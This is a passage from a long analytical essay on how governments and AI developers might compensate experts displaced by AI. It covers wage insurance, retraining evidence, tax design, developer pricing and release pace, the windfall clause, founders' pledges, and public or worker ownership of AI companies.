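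In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance gave extra help to workers whom the Department of Labor judged to have lost their jobs because of international trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that the workers whose petitions the department rejected had similar observable characteristics to those it accepted, so officials were treating people in much the same position differently. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for a similar programme for automation, which could start at about $700 million a year, or $700 a year for each worker if AI displaced a million people.

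Replacing a professional's income raises a different question of fairness, because people who always earned less may have to pay for it. Imagine equal numbers of reviewers on $100,000 and cleaners on $40,000, with a benefit that pays anyone who loses their job half their old salary for a year. If 5 percent of each group lose their jobs every year, a 2.5 percent tax on wages covers the cost. Cleaners get smaller benefits but also pay less tax. If AI instead displaces 10 percent of the reviewers and 2 percent of the cleaners each year, the tax must rise to nearly 3.9 percent, and each cleaner pays about $1,540 a year for cover worth $400.

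The cleaners would have good reason to object. A government could respond by charging riskier professions more, or by taking the money from the gains that AI produces. It could also pay everyone the same, though a flat benefit would not account for the mortgage a reviewer took on when her salary seemed safe. Someone who didn't know which job she would have might well choose a benefit linked to previous pay for a year or two, to give her time to adjust, and a flat one after that.

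### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic (2026) proposed something close to this in its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, which covers the United States. Anthropic sells the systems that may cause the problem, so it has an interest in the answer. The framework ties each group of measures to a level of unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main measures | What a displaced expert would get |
|---|---|---|
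| About 5 percent | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, easier entry to licensed occupations, capital accounts | Part of the lost pay, for a limited time, after taking a worse job |
| About 10 percent | Unemployment insurance that lengthens automatically, help for hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs | Longer benefits, then enough for food, housing and healthcare |
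| Above historical peaks | Still longer benefits, more generous wage insurance, new taxes, perhaps a basic income | In the end, the same as other people without work |

The payments for basic needs would also go to people new to the job market who have searched for work and found none, so this is one of the few proposals that would help the law graduate. People who take jobs in fields where workers are scarce, such as care or teaching, would get more. At this level Anthropic would also support regulation that manages the pace of displacement, if it applied to every firm.

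Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third tier. It lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use as possible sources of money, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. It also warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if demand for human work falls permanently, because they tie income more closely to having a job. In that case, it expects some of the earlier tiers' tools to be phased out.

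The unemployment rate is a poor measure of whether experts are being displaced. If 340,000 American professionals lost their jobs at once, the rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points, and it wouldn't rise at all if they all moved straight into worse-paid work. Anthropic recognises this and wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income too. But Anthropic keeps unemployment as the main trigger, so a profession could collapse while the country stayed in the first tier.

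Anthropic's most important claim for experts is that long-term benefits should converge on a common floor. It argues that once displacement lasts for years, benefits proportional to old salaries are hard to justify on grounds of fairness or cost. The cleaners' complaint supports this. After five years, a former reviewer and a graduate who never got a job are in much the same position, and it would be odd to pay the reviewer several times as much because she once had better luck.

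A reviewer might object that she paid higher taxes for thirty years on the understanding that she was insured. But unemployment insurance premiums pay for months of cover, not decades. Her objection is stronger if she is 58 and can't realistically start again, and letting payments fall to the floor more slowly for older workers would meet it. Society would still be protecting her from poverty rather than compensating her for losing her career.

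### What wage insurance and retraining achieve

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. In the American trade programme, workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half the difference for up to two years without retraining. Younger workers got training and extended unemployment benefits. Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They compared those just over 50 with those just under because people who took the payments may differ in other ways from people who didn't, as the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics explains. Rules for disability benefits also change at 50, so the economists used workers whose petitions had been rejected to remove that effect.

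Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. They earned more mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner, and there was no sign that they ended up in worse jobs. The government gained money overall because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

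Earlier trials abroad went less well. A Canadian scheme offered a random sample of workers in five cities 75 percent of the difference between their old and new wages for two years, provided they found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few used it, and the effects were modest. In the American programme, over 40 percent of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme for older workers also had few takers, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job. The rules for claiming therefore seem to matter as much as the idea of topping up wages.

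The American results held at every level of education, but the workers earned about $17,000 a year on average after losing their jobs, counting time without work. That is far below law-firm pay, and the programme excluded people whose new jobs paid more than roughly $50,000. Without such a ceiling, a reviewer whose pay fell from $100,000 to $75,000 would get $12,500 a year for two years.

The evidence on retraining is more mixed. Most of it concerns courses funded under the federal Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. A revised version of *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.9 million periods of training and compares trainees with similar people who got only help in looking for work. For trainees whose old occupations were highly exposed to AI, the gain in earnings grew from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. Hyman,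 Lahey and colleagues attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed work.

Those gains may not last through a downturn. The abstract of the first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), attributes them to the years when employers were most short of staff. It also reports that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29 percent less than those who took more general courses. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the exposed trainees were mostly people such as customer service staff, cashiers and office clerks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how patent lawyers would fare after retraining.

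*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) is less encouraging. It uses more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation. Many returned to their old field, and the wage gains may reflect recovery from an unusually bad year. The two studies measure exposure differently, and the larger set of records probably includes many people who took no course. A government that followed Parr and offered retraining to displaced experts would be relying on conflicting results from clerks and cashiers.

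### Which tax should pay?

Anthropic notes that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so if AI moves income from workers to owners, the government collects a smaller share of a growing economy just as more people need support. Suppose the government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of profits. It would have collected $240,000 a year on the eight reviewers' combined salaries of $800,000. If all of that became profit, it would collect $120,000, and paying the eight half their old salaries for a year would cost $400,000. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that displaced workers also stop paying into Social Security and Medicare.

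A robot tax is meant to correct this bias. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI by the token, defines it as a way to tax automated and human labour roughly equally. Some versions charge firms for layoffs caused by automation, so officials must decide which layoffs automation caused. South Korea's "robot tax" was really a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one evaluation suggested that this change might be a cost-effective way to create jobs, while other scholars doubt that anyone can define or administer robot taxes well.

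Token taxes are easier to audit, since developers already count tokens when they bill customers. But a token tax on developers' sales, like a levy on licences, raises nothing if the law firm switches to a free open model. A 15 percent tax on computing raises $30,000 either way, because both systems use $200,000 worth of computing.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, think a token tax would reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. In their model, though, software eventually becomes so abundant that it earns almost none of the economy's income, which leaves the token tax little to tax. Income goes instead to what stays scarce, which is human work that AI can't do or, if AI can do everything, machines such as computers and robots. The same economists, in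 *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), calculate that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. That is rather late for displaced experts, since many will have lost pay long before then.

A tax on profits does not change the price of each use of AI, but it collects little from a developer that spends all its revenue on its next model. A capital gains tax collects from the developer's shareholders, though normally only when they sell their shares.

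Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, add an unexpected candidate, the engineers and researchers who build AI. In their model, AI competes directly with some workers, such as translators and legal clerks, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. AI builders' wages grow faster than the economy, while most other people's wages grow at the same rate as the economy. The table applies their formulas to a simple case in which developers compete, only builders can make AI, builders and replaceable workers are equal in number, and everyone earns $100,000 at the start.

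| Productivity of AI | Replaceable worker's wage | Builder's wage | Tax on builders that restores the other's $100,000 | Tax on builders that makes both equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When firms start to use it | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times as high | $50,000 | $200,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 times as high | $25,000 | $400,000 | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to keep replaceable workers from losing out rises and then falls, because builders' wages eventually grow faster than those workers' losses. A tax that shares the gains equally has to keep rising.

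If one company controls AI, it charges more and slows adoption, and part of the gain becomes its profit. In the same example, when AI is four times as productive, the company makes about $24,000 for each replaceable worker, but each of those workers has lost about $31,000. Taxing away the whole profit would not cover that loss, so leaving nobody worse off also requires a tax of about 5 percent on builders. Jackson and Kanik find that profits exceed the losses only once AI is almost six times as productive as at the start, and a profit tax is then enough. A tax on builders alone would be enough at every stage, but builders would then pay all the compensation while the company kept its profit.

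The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work and that builders don't emigrate. Whom to tax also depends on what stays scarce. If AI learns to build AI, engineers may become as replaceable as translators, and the income will go to whoever owns the machines, as Growiec and colleagues expect. Jackson and Kanik suggest that the tax could then fall on chips, energy or land instead. A government could sensibly begin by taxing highly paid AI staff and profits, and be ready to shift the tax to capital.

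Growiec and colleagues point out that paying everyone the same basic income leaves the differences between their incomes unchanged, so any narrowing comes from taxing capital to pay for it. The payment would also have to rise with income from capital, or it would soon become trivial, and owners of capital would lobby against the increases. In pilot schemes, people have generally worked only slightly less and felt more secure, but no country has permanently adopted a basic income. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025.

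### Slow governments and foreign gains

Agreeing that society should compensate displaced workers does not help them if the government acts too late. Amodei compares the slowness of legislators to that of Tolkien's Treebeard. Anthropic notes that during the pandemic many American states took months to pay emergency unemployment benefits because their computer systems were outdated, and that they wrongly paid out billions of dollars. Rules that extend benefits automatically would help, but those the United States has had since 1970 can take effect so late that Congress has repeatedly had to step in.

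Rawls's division of labour between public institutions and private actors is weakest while displaced experts are still waiting for public support. If a firm dismisses its experts this year and the law that would support them arrives in three years, the firm can't claim that just institutions have already settled what it owes. It might reasonably pay severance until public support begins.

Gains that arise abroad are harder to tax. Suppose a Polish law firm licenses the system from an American developer. Poland can tax the $500,000 that the firm or its clients save, but it can't tax the developer's $100,000 unless it taxes sales. Most rich countries already do this through a value-added tax, though business customers can usually reclaim it. Anthropic's 2025 list includes a proposal by the tax expert David Gamage to tax companies according to where their customers are, which would make it pointless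 to book profits in a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues think heavier taxes on capital need international agreement, because owners can move their money.

None of this helps a translator in Manila whose clients were publishers in New York. The publishers and the developer are in the United States, so the Philippines has lost her income and has no new gain to tax. It could tax other Filipinos to support her, but Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* warns that local insurance can fail badly when a whole region suffers the same loss. Rawls applied his difference principle within a single society, so it gives her no claim on American taxpayers. Hypothetical insurance could include her, since someone who doesn't know her risk might not know her country either, but no government collects premiums for such insurance.

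## What a developer should do on its own: price, pace and pledges

The developer whose system took the translator's work in Manila can act without waiting for a government to insure her, which none is about to do. The developer sets the price, decides what to build and when to release it, and keeps the profit. It has these choices in every country where it has customers. They can involve trade-offs, because a price high enough to keep translators in work also stops some people from getting anything translated.

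### What to charge

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude in *Price of Intelligence* that a developer that cares about more than profit should usually charge less than the profit-maximizing price, even though firms would replace fewer people if it charged more.

Their starting point is the ordinary profit-seeking price. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of document review at a price P, and could sell one more by lowering the price for everyone. The demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. One more unit is 1 percent more sales, so the developer has to cut its price by 1/e percent, which costs it P/e across the 100 units it was already selling. The new unit brings in P and costs MC to supply. (MC is marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, here mostly computing.) A developer that wants only profit therefore expands until P − MC − P/e is zero,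 or

(P − MC)/P = 1/e

Economists call this Lerner's rule. But the P/e that the developer gives up doesn't disappear, because its customers keep it. If the developer values a dollar of benefit to the public as much as 50 cents of its own profit, the price cut hurts it only half as much, and it expands until the left side equals 0.5/e. Lehr and Restrepo write the general rule as (P − MC)/P = M/e, where M sums up the developer's motives. In words:

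M = 1 − access + (fairness + stability) × (human work ÷ AI work)

The 1 represents the profit motive. Access is the weight on a dollar of public benefit, 0.5 in the example. Fairness and stability are included because a cheaper system also lowers the pay of people who still do the work themselves. Fairness is positive if those people are poorer than average and negative if they are richer. Stability is always positive and represents reluctance to cut anyone's pay. Both matter less as AI does more of the work, since a price cut then helps many customers and hurts few workers.

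The developer in the law-firm example charges $300,000 for a service that costs it $200,000, so its margin is a third of the price. That maximises its profit if the demand elasticity is 3. If it gave access a weight of 0.5 and ignored the other two motives, its margin would be a sixth of the price, and it would charge $240,000. The firm or its clients would gain the $60,000 difference, and the eight reviewers would get none of it.

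To put numbers on the rule, Lehr and Restrepo supposed, for each of 525 American occupations in turn, that a single developer could replace the workers at half the cost of their labour. They assumed that the system works as well as a person without supervision, and that 4 percent of the workers leave the occupation each year, so that half have gone after about 17 years. Their socially minded developer will give up $1 of profit to bring the public $2 of benefit or to spare displaced workers $2 in lost wages. The markups below are percentages of cost, so a markup of 50 percent is a third of the price.

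| What the developer values | Markup at the start | Markup in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | About 32% | 50% |
| Profit and access | About 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable wages | Above the profit-only level, most of all for low-paid work | 50% |
| Profit, access, fairness and stable wages | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for well-paid work | 20% |

The profit-only markup starts low because the developer still has to compete with the workers, and it rises as they leave.

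### Why well-paid experts get less protection

In the model, people and AI systems do identical work, so they earn the same price for it. If a reviewer earning $100,000 a year stays in the job after a developer that seeks only profit enters the market, her pay would fall to about $66,000. If the developer also valued customers' access, her pay would fall to about $57,500.

Lehr and Restrepo accept this cost for well-paid work partly because of who does it. They take their fairness weights from the American tax system, assuming that its rates reflect how much voters care about people at each income. With those weights, an extra dollar counts as about 88 cents when it goes to people in the best-paid jobs, and as only about $1.01 when it goes to people in the worst-paid jobs. Cashiers come from households of all kinds and on average sit at the 42nd percentile of household income, while the average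 economist sits at the 90th.

The stability motive makes a bigger difference. The developer in the model counts customers' savings in dollars but workers' losses as a percentage of their old pay. A price cut that lowers pay by 10 percent saves customers $10,000 on the work of a reviewer earning $100,000 but only $3,000 on the work of a cashier earning $30,000. The developer counts the two workers' losses equally, but protecting the cashier's pay costs customers much less.

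A reviewer could object that this percentage doesn't capture her whole loss. She took on student debt expecting that salary, and the model doesn't include debt. It also assumes that she can change occupation as easily as the cashier, which is doubtful for someone whose skill took a decade to learn.

The case for protecting her comes from an older idea. In *Trade Policy and Economic Welfare* (1974), the economist W. Max Corden suggested that governments shield industries from imports, at a cost to everyone else, to try to keep any large group, rich or poor, from suffering a significant fall in real income. People think such a fall is unfair, especially when a deliberate decision causes it, and everyone is safer if they can expect the same protection. Lehr and Restrepo's stability motive is a version of this idea, but it counts only lost wages and ignores the cheaper goods that workers can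 buy.

Corden's idea fits displaced experts well because it explains why a loss matters even to someone who remains comfortable. But it protects whatever people happened to have when the change began. Some of the reviewers' $100,000 came from clients who had no cheaper choice, and people who could never afford a lawyer have no old income for the idea to protect. It seems better as a reason for gradual change than as a reason to keep AI expensive. Lehr and Restrepo similarly conclude that a developer that values both access and stability would start with a higher price and lower it as people move to other work.

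Even the gradual start loses its purpose when the system is very cheap. If AI costs a fifth as much as the worker instead of half, it soon does nearly all the work, so the stability motive barely changes the price. The law firm's system costs a quarter as much as the people it replaces.

Competition changes the advice because it already brings prices close to cost. By Lehr and Restrepo's formula, four identical developers that cared only about profit would charge a markup of about 9 percent instead of 50 percent. Cutting prices further would do little for access, so the main reason to depart from the ordinary price would be concern for workers, which would push the price up. But their calculation assumes that all the developers share this concern. If only one of the four raised its price, its customers could go to the other three.

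Lehr and Restrepo also oppose taxing AI to protect workers if one developer dominates, because a monopolist's high price already protects workers at customers' expense. A government that could control only the supply of AI and gave equal weight to welfare and stability would want a markup of about 7 percent on systems that replace the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent on those that replace the best paid. Their argument counts against the token taxes that other economists favour, but much less against taxes on profits.

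Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper discloses. Its advice that developers earn less goes against an AI company's financial interest, but its advice against taxing AI serves that interest. The larger weakness is that price is the developer's only tool in the model. A real developer could keep charging the law firm $300,000 and give the extra $60,000 to the eight reviewers, or $7,500 each. The higher price would keep some potential customers from buying, but someone who cares most about the displaced workers might still prefer it.

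### Building tools that need people

A developer can also try to build systems that make experts more useful instead of replacing them. The economist Anton Korinek argues for this kind of steering in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He says that the theorem behind the "invisible hand" concerns how markets use existing resources, and that there is no theoretical reason to expect markets to pick the most desirable inventions. A firm that saves a salary doesn't count the dismissed worker's isolation and loss of purpose, so it has too much reason to buy systems that replace people.

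Anthropic similarly distinguishes between producing the same output with fewer people and producing more with the same number. It offers business customers training alongside the technology and wants them to decide in advance how to use the time saved. Amodei writes that the company works with customers to find new uses and sources of revenue rather than focusing only on cutting costs.

But the customer makes the final choice, and a tool that makes each reviewer five times faster also lets a firm dismiss four out of five. The number of reviewers it needs depends on how much more work clients want when it gets cheaper. If the law firm passed on its whole saving, the price of review would halve. With a demand elasticity of 1, clients would send twice as many documents and the firm would need four reviewers instead of two. With an elasticity of 3, clients would send eight times as many and the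 firm would need sixteen, more than it had before AI.

An elasticity of 3 is probably far too high for document review, since few people start lawsuits because reading is cheaper. It is more plausible for translation or simple software, where much potential work goes undone because it costs too much. In those fields, a developer that keeps people in the process and charges little may do more for experts than one that tries to protect them with high prices. Lehr and Restrepo's conclusion that low prices hurt the remaining workers depends on their assumption that the system needs no human help.

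### Slowing down alone

Anthropic wants any rules on the pace of displacement to bind every firm because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". This seems to include deployers as well as developers. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in Anthropic's registration document, where the company treats limiting the pace of frontier AI development as a job for the whole industry rather than one company.

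As a claim about incentives, this is often right. Take two developers whose systems could both replace the eight reviewers. If both wait a year, the reviewers keep their jobs for a year. If only one waits, the firm buys from the other, so the reviewers lose their jobs just as soon and the developer that waited loses $100,000. Each does better by selling now, whatever the other does, so both sell, even if both would prefer that neither did. They can't easily agree to wait, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting sales. Korinek adds that the least scrupulous people tend to take the business that others refuse.

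But the argument assumes that the rival is ready. A developer six months ahead of its rivals can wait nearly that long without losing the market. Waiting would cost it $50,000 in margin for each firm like this one, while the eight workers would keep $400,000 in pay. Replacing them makes the economy better off only if they soon find decent work, so waiting makes most sense when jobs are scarce. Even the brief delay that a short lead allows would then help them.

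A developer with no lead over its competitors has a good excuse for not holding back its product alone, but that doesn't excuse it from the many steps that don't involve holding back. It can tell law firms and law schools a few months ahead what its next model will do, with little harm to itself, and it can win customers by cutting its price. It can also give away profit it has already earned without losing ground to competitors, unless investors leave for less generous companies. And a developer that says only common rules can work should support those rules when a legislature considers them, including rules that would cost it money.

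Some philosophers doubt that "someone else would do it" is an excuse even when it is true. Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job working on them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and push the research further. Williams thinks George may still refuse, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do. The example supports displaced experts' case against a developer only if the developer's act is wrong in itself. Most people don't think it wrong to sell a system that reads documents. But if a developer deceived reviewers to get their work and then trained the system on it, the developer would not be excused by the fact that a rival would have done the same.

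### Promising a share of a windfall

A developer can also promise in advance to share very large profits, before anyone knows who will earn them. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract of this kind. A company that signed it would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on the next band, up to 10 percent, and half of everything above that. If world output is $120 trillion, roughly today's level, the payments work out like this:

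| Annual profit | At 1% | At 20% | At 50% | Total owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| $300 billion | $1.8 billion | 0 | 0 | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $160 billion | 0 | $170.8 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | $10.8 billion | $2,160 billion | $1,500 billion | $3,670.8 billion | 24.5% |

O'Keefe and colleagues kept the rates low at first so that companies that sign can still compete with those that don't. As a result, the clause does nothing for the first workers displaced. A developer that earned $100,000 from each law firm would need 1.2 million such firms to reach the first threshold of $120 billion, even if it spent nothing on research. By then, firms would have dismissed 9.6 million reviewers.

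The scheme has two advantages over a tax. It needs only the consent of a few companies, and the money can cross borders, so it could reach the translator in Manila. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and their clause could relieve a company if tax and payments together became too heavy a burden. They also worry that companies would avoid it through accounting or loopholes.

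They think American law allows managers to sign such a promise, because courts judge a corporate gift by its likely cost when the company commits to it. They compare it to the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when others had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion, but they were reasonable pay at the time. In their example, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and in that case the clause would cost it about $488 billion a year. After discounting for time and the small chance, they put the cost of signing at about $649 million, some 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

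The promise costs little only while hardly anyone believes the company will have to keep it. If the chance were 20 percent, it would cost about $13 billion, and shareholders would be much more likely to object. It is therefore a good promise to secure early, because it is hard to get from a developer whose investors now expect enormous profits.

### Promises that can be withdrawn

OpenAI made a related promise early on, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. In May 2025, months before the restructuring removed the cap, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the arrangement made sense when one company might dominate the field, but not when there were many strong competitors.

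This argument has some merit, since competition makes gigantic profits less likely. But if such profits are unlikely, keeping the limit would have cost investors little. They gain from its removal mainly in the case it was written for, an enormous windfall. The nonprofit got shares in exchange, but the ordinary people who stood to benefit had no vote and had to rely on the nonprofit's directors and the state officials who reviewed the deal. The limit lasted six years, even though it was part of the company's legal structure, which is much firmer than a public statement.

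The pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders are weaker in form. Their promise to give away 80 percent of their shares was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes it as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. They haven't decided when, how much or to whom they will give, and they can't sell most of their shares for months. They could also give the shares away without losing their say over the controlling vote, since each founder needs to keep only 2 percent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the offering, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

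Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment, because the company has already put in the shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November 2026. The board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists AI's effects on workers among the problems the money could address, perhaps through direct payments to particular groups. If the fund spent 4 percent of its value a year, it could pay about 237,000 people $12,500 each, half of what a reviewer now earning $75,000 would lose. But the fund has no timetable for paying anything out, and it is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving.

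Whether such promises discharge a duty depends on the kind of duty. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), distinguishes debts of justice, which a particular person can claim as a right, from duties of charity, which we must perform but don't owe to any particular person or at any fixed time. The founders' pledge fits Mill's description of charity almost exactly. If they owe displaced workers nothing in particular, there is nothing wrong with leaving the recipients open, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The philosopher Peter Singer sees it as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

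If a developer does owe the reviewers something, however, a revocable pledge pays none of it, because the developer can still change its mind. Giving the same amount to a hospital would not settle the debt either. The pledge is at most evidence of good intentions, and founders who use it to argue against a tax are asking the public to give up a certain payment for an uncertain one.

There is a sensible argument for keeping some freedom over how the money is used, because nobody knows which occupations will collapse, and a fund that had to spend its money on retraining translators could waste it. But a developer can fix the amount without fixing the use, by giving the shares irrevocably to a body it doesn't control and stating what kind of loss the money is for. It could also pay a small part now to people who have already lost work. Anthropic's existing $200 million commitment on AI and jobs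 doesn't quite match this arrangement. Anthropic's *Economic Research* gives a usual size of $5 million to $30 million per project for the research fund, which invites proposals from universities and research institutes, among others.

Even when a gift is irrevocable, the developer still decides how much it owes. DeVaan, who has studied the giving of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse", and that the public has to define these companies' altruistic mandate. This is a strong argument against letting pledges replace taxes, but the money is still worth accepting in the meantime. A reviewer who lost her job this year would be better off with an inadequate payment from a self-interested company than with nothing while the public decides what companies owe.

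## The view that the public or the workers should own a stake

Experts who lose their work to AI and live on a founder's gifts or state benefits depend on the founder or on whoever wins the next election. Some people conclude that these experts, along with everyone else, should own part of the companies that gain from AI. They prefer predistribution, which makes incomes more equal before tax by spreading ownership or bargaining power, to redistribution, which taxes income or wealth and transfers it to others.

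### What shares do that taxes can't

A public stake in a developer can gain value when a tax on its profits would raise nothing. A developer that spends all its income on its next model reports no profit to tax, but its shares may still rise in value. If the developer instead makes a profit of $10 billion and pays it all out, the public gets $5 billion whether it owns half the shares or taxes profits at 50 percent.

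Returns on shares can also compound. Shares worth $10,000 that return 5 percent a year after inflation grow to about $43,000 in 30 years if their owner reinvests the returns. A benefit of $500 a year builds no wealth unless people save it. But reinvesting is harder for people who need the money, as a reviewer who has just lost her salary probably does.

The political argument is stronger. A shareholder gets her dividend because she owns the share. She doesn't have to show that she is looking for work, and a government that wants to cut her off has to take her property. Britain's Child Trust Funds came close to testing this. The government paid into an account for every child born from September 2002, at first £250 or more. The coalition that took office in 2010 cut the payments and then ended the scheme for children born after 2 January 2011, but the six million or so children who already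 had accounts kept them.

The British economist James Meade argued for spreading ownership in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that a few people would own highly automated industries that needed hardly any staff, and that most others would end up as their servants, an outcome he called the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". He thought that employers would hire fewer people if unions forced wages up, and that taxes high enough to offset the inequality would discourage work and saving. So he wanted to spread property, partly by taxing inheritances in a way that encouraged people to leave money to those who had little. He also valued the independence that property brings, since someone with savings can turn down a bad job.

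Rawls took the idea of a property-owning democracy from Meade. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he contrasts it with welfare-state capitalism, which lets a small class own most of the productive assets and then supplements the incomes of the poorest. A property-owning democracy spreads the assets from the start, and Rawls counts education and trained skills among them.

That last point matters for displaced experts. A reviewer on $100,000 owned no machines, but she owned her training, which was a productive asset. Training experts was one of the main ways rich countries had spread ownership beyond people with money. If a system does her work at a quarter of the cost, her training loses much of its value, while the assets that gain value belong to far fewer people. Rawls's theory would then favour replacing what she lost with some other kind of capital, but not giving more of it to her than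 to a cleaner who never had a valuable skill.

### Who would hold the shares

| Form of ownership | Who holds the shares | Who votes | What a dismissed reviewer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | The state | A public board, or nobody | The same payments or services as everyone else |
| Individual capital account | Each person | Usually the fund manager | Her account |
| Employee or cooperative ownership | The staff | The staff or their trustees | Often only the price of her shares |
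| Nationalisation | The state | Ministers or the managers they appoint | Whatever the government decides to spend on her |

Cooperative ownership would have helped the ten reviewers most. If they had owned their review business, they could have licensed the system for $300,000, kept charging $1,000,000 and shared the remaining $700,000. Each would have earned $70,000 for one day's work a week, since the system leaves only two full-time jobs. But a rival that employed two reviewers and paid the same licence fee would have had costs of $500,000. If clients could have bargained the price down to that, the ten would have had $200,000 to share, or $20,000 each. They would still have decided for themselves whether to license the system and how to divide the work.

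Employee shareholders also risk losing their savings and their jobs together, for example if clients buy the AI system themselves and stop using the firm. Staff ownership of AI developers is already common, but it benefits the developers' engineers rather than the translators whose work the AI replaces.

Governments have tried to spread employee ownership by law. The Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed in 1976 that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to funds that workers controlled. At a 10 percent rate of profit, the funds would have owned half of a company after about 35 years. Sweden adopted a much weaker version in 1984, and a centre-right government abolished it after winning the 1991 election. Britain's Labour Party proposed in 2018 that companies with more than 250 staff put 1 percent of their shares a year into a workers' fund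 until it held 10 percent. Dismissed workers could not have taken any shares with them. The plan would have capped each worker's dividend at £500 a year and given the rest to the state.

A person keeps a capital account when she changes jobs or stops working. The Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025 give $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in American shares. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes something similar for adults, with a stake in technology stocks. The difficulty is building a large enough account. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. At the same return, it takes $500,000 to yield the $25,000 a year that a reviewer loses by moving from a $100,000 job to one that pays $75,000.

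Nationalisation gives the state complete ownership but may not bring it much money. Meade observed in *Agathotopia* (1989) that when Britain nationalised industries after the war, it compensated the owners with interest-bearing bonds, so the government got control and the old owners kept an income. He proposed the reverse, which he called "topsy-turvy nationalisation". The state would gradually acquire about half of the nation's shares, not interfere in management, and pay the return to everyone as a social dividend.

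His remark about compensation applies to public wealth funds too. A government that borrows to buy shares at the market price gains only if the shares return more than the interest on the loan. To shift wealth towards the public, it has to tax the shares away, accept them as a gift, or pay for them with something it already has, such as oil.

### What the Sanders bill would do

Senator Sanders chose to tax them away. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced on 18 June 2026, would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part, and the tax would fall only on that part.

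A company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each would own half as much of the company as before. The bill calls for the Treasury to hold half of every class of share, so at Anthropic it would probably get half of the founders' special voting class and half of the class that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect directors.

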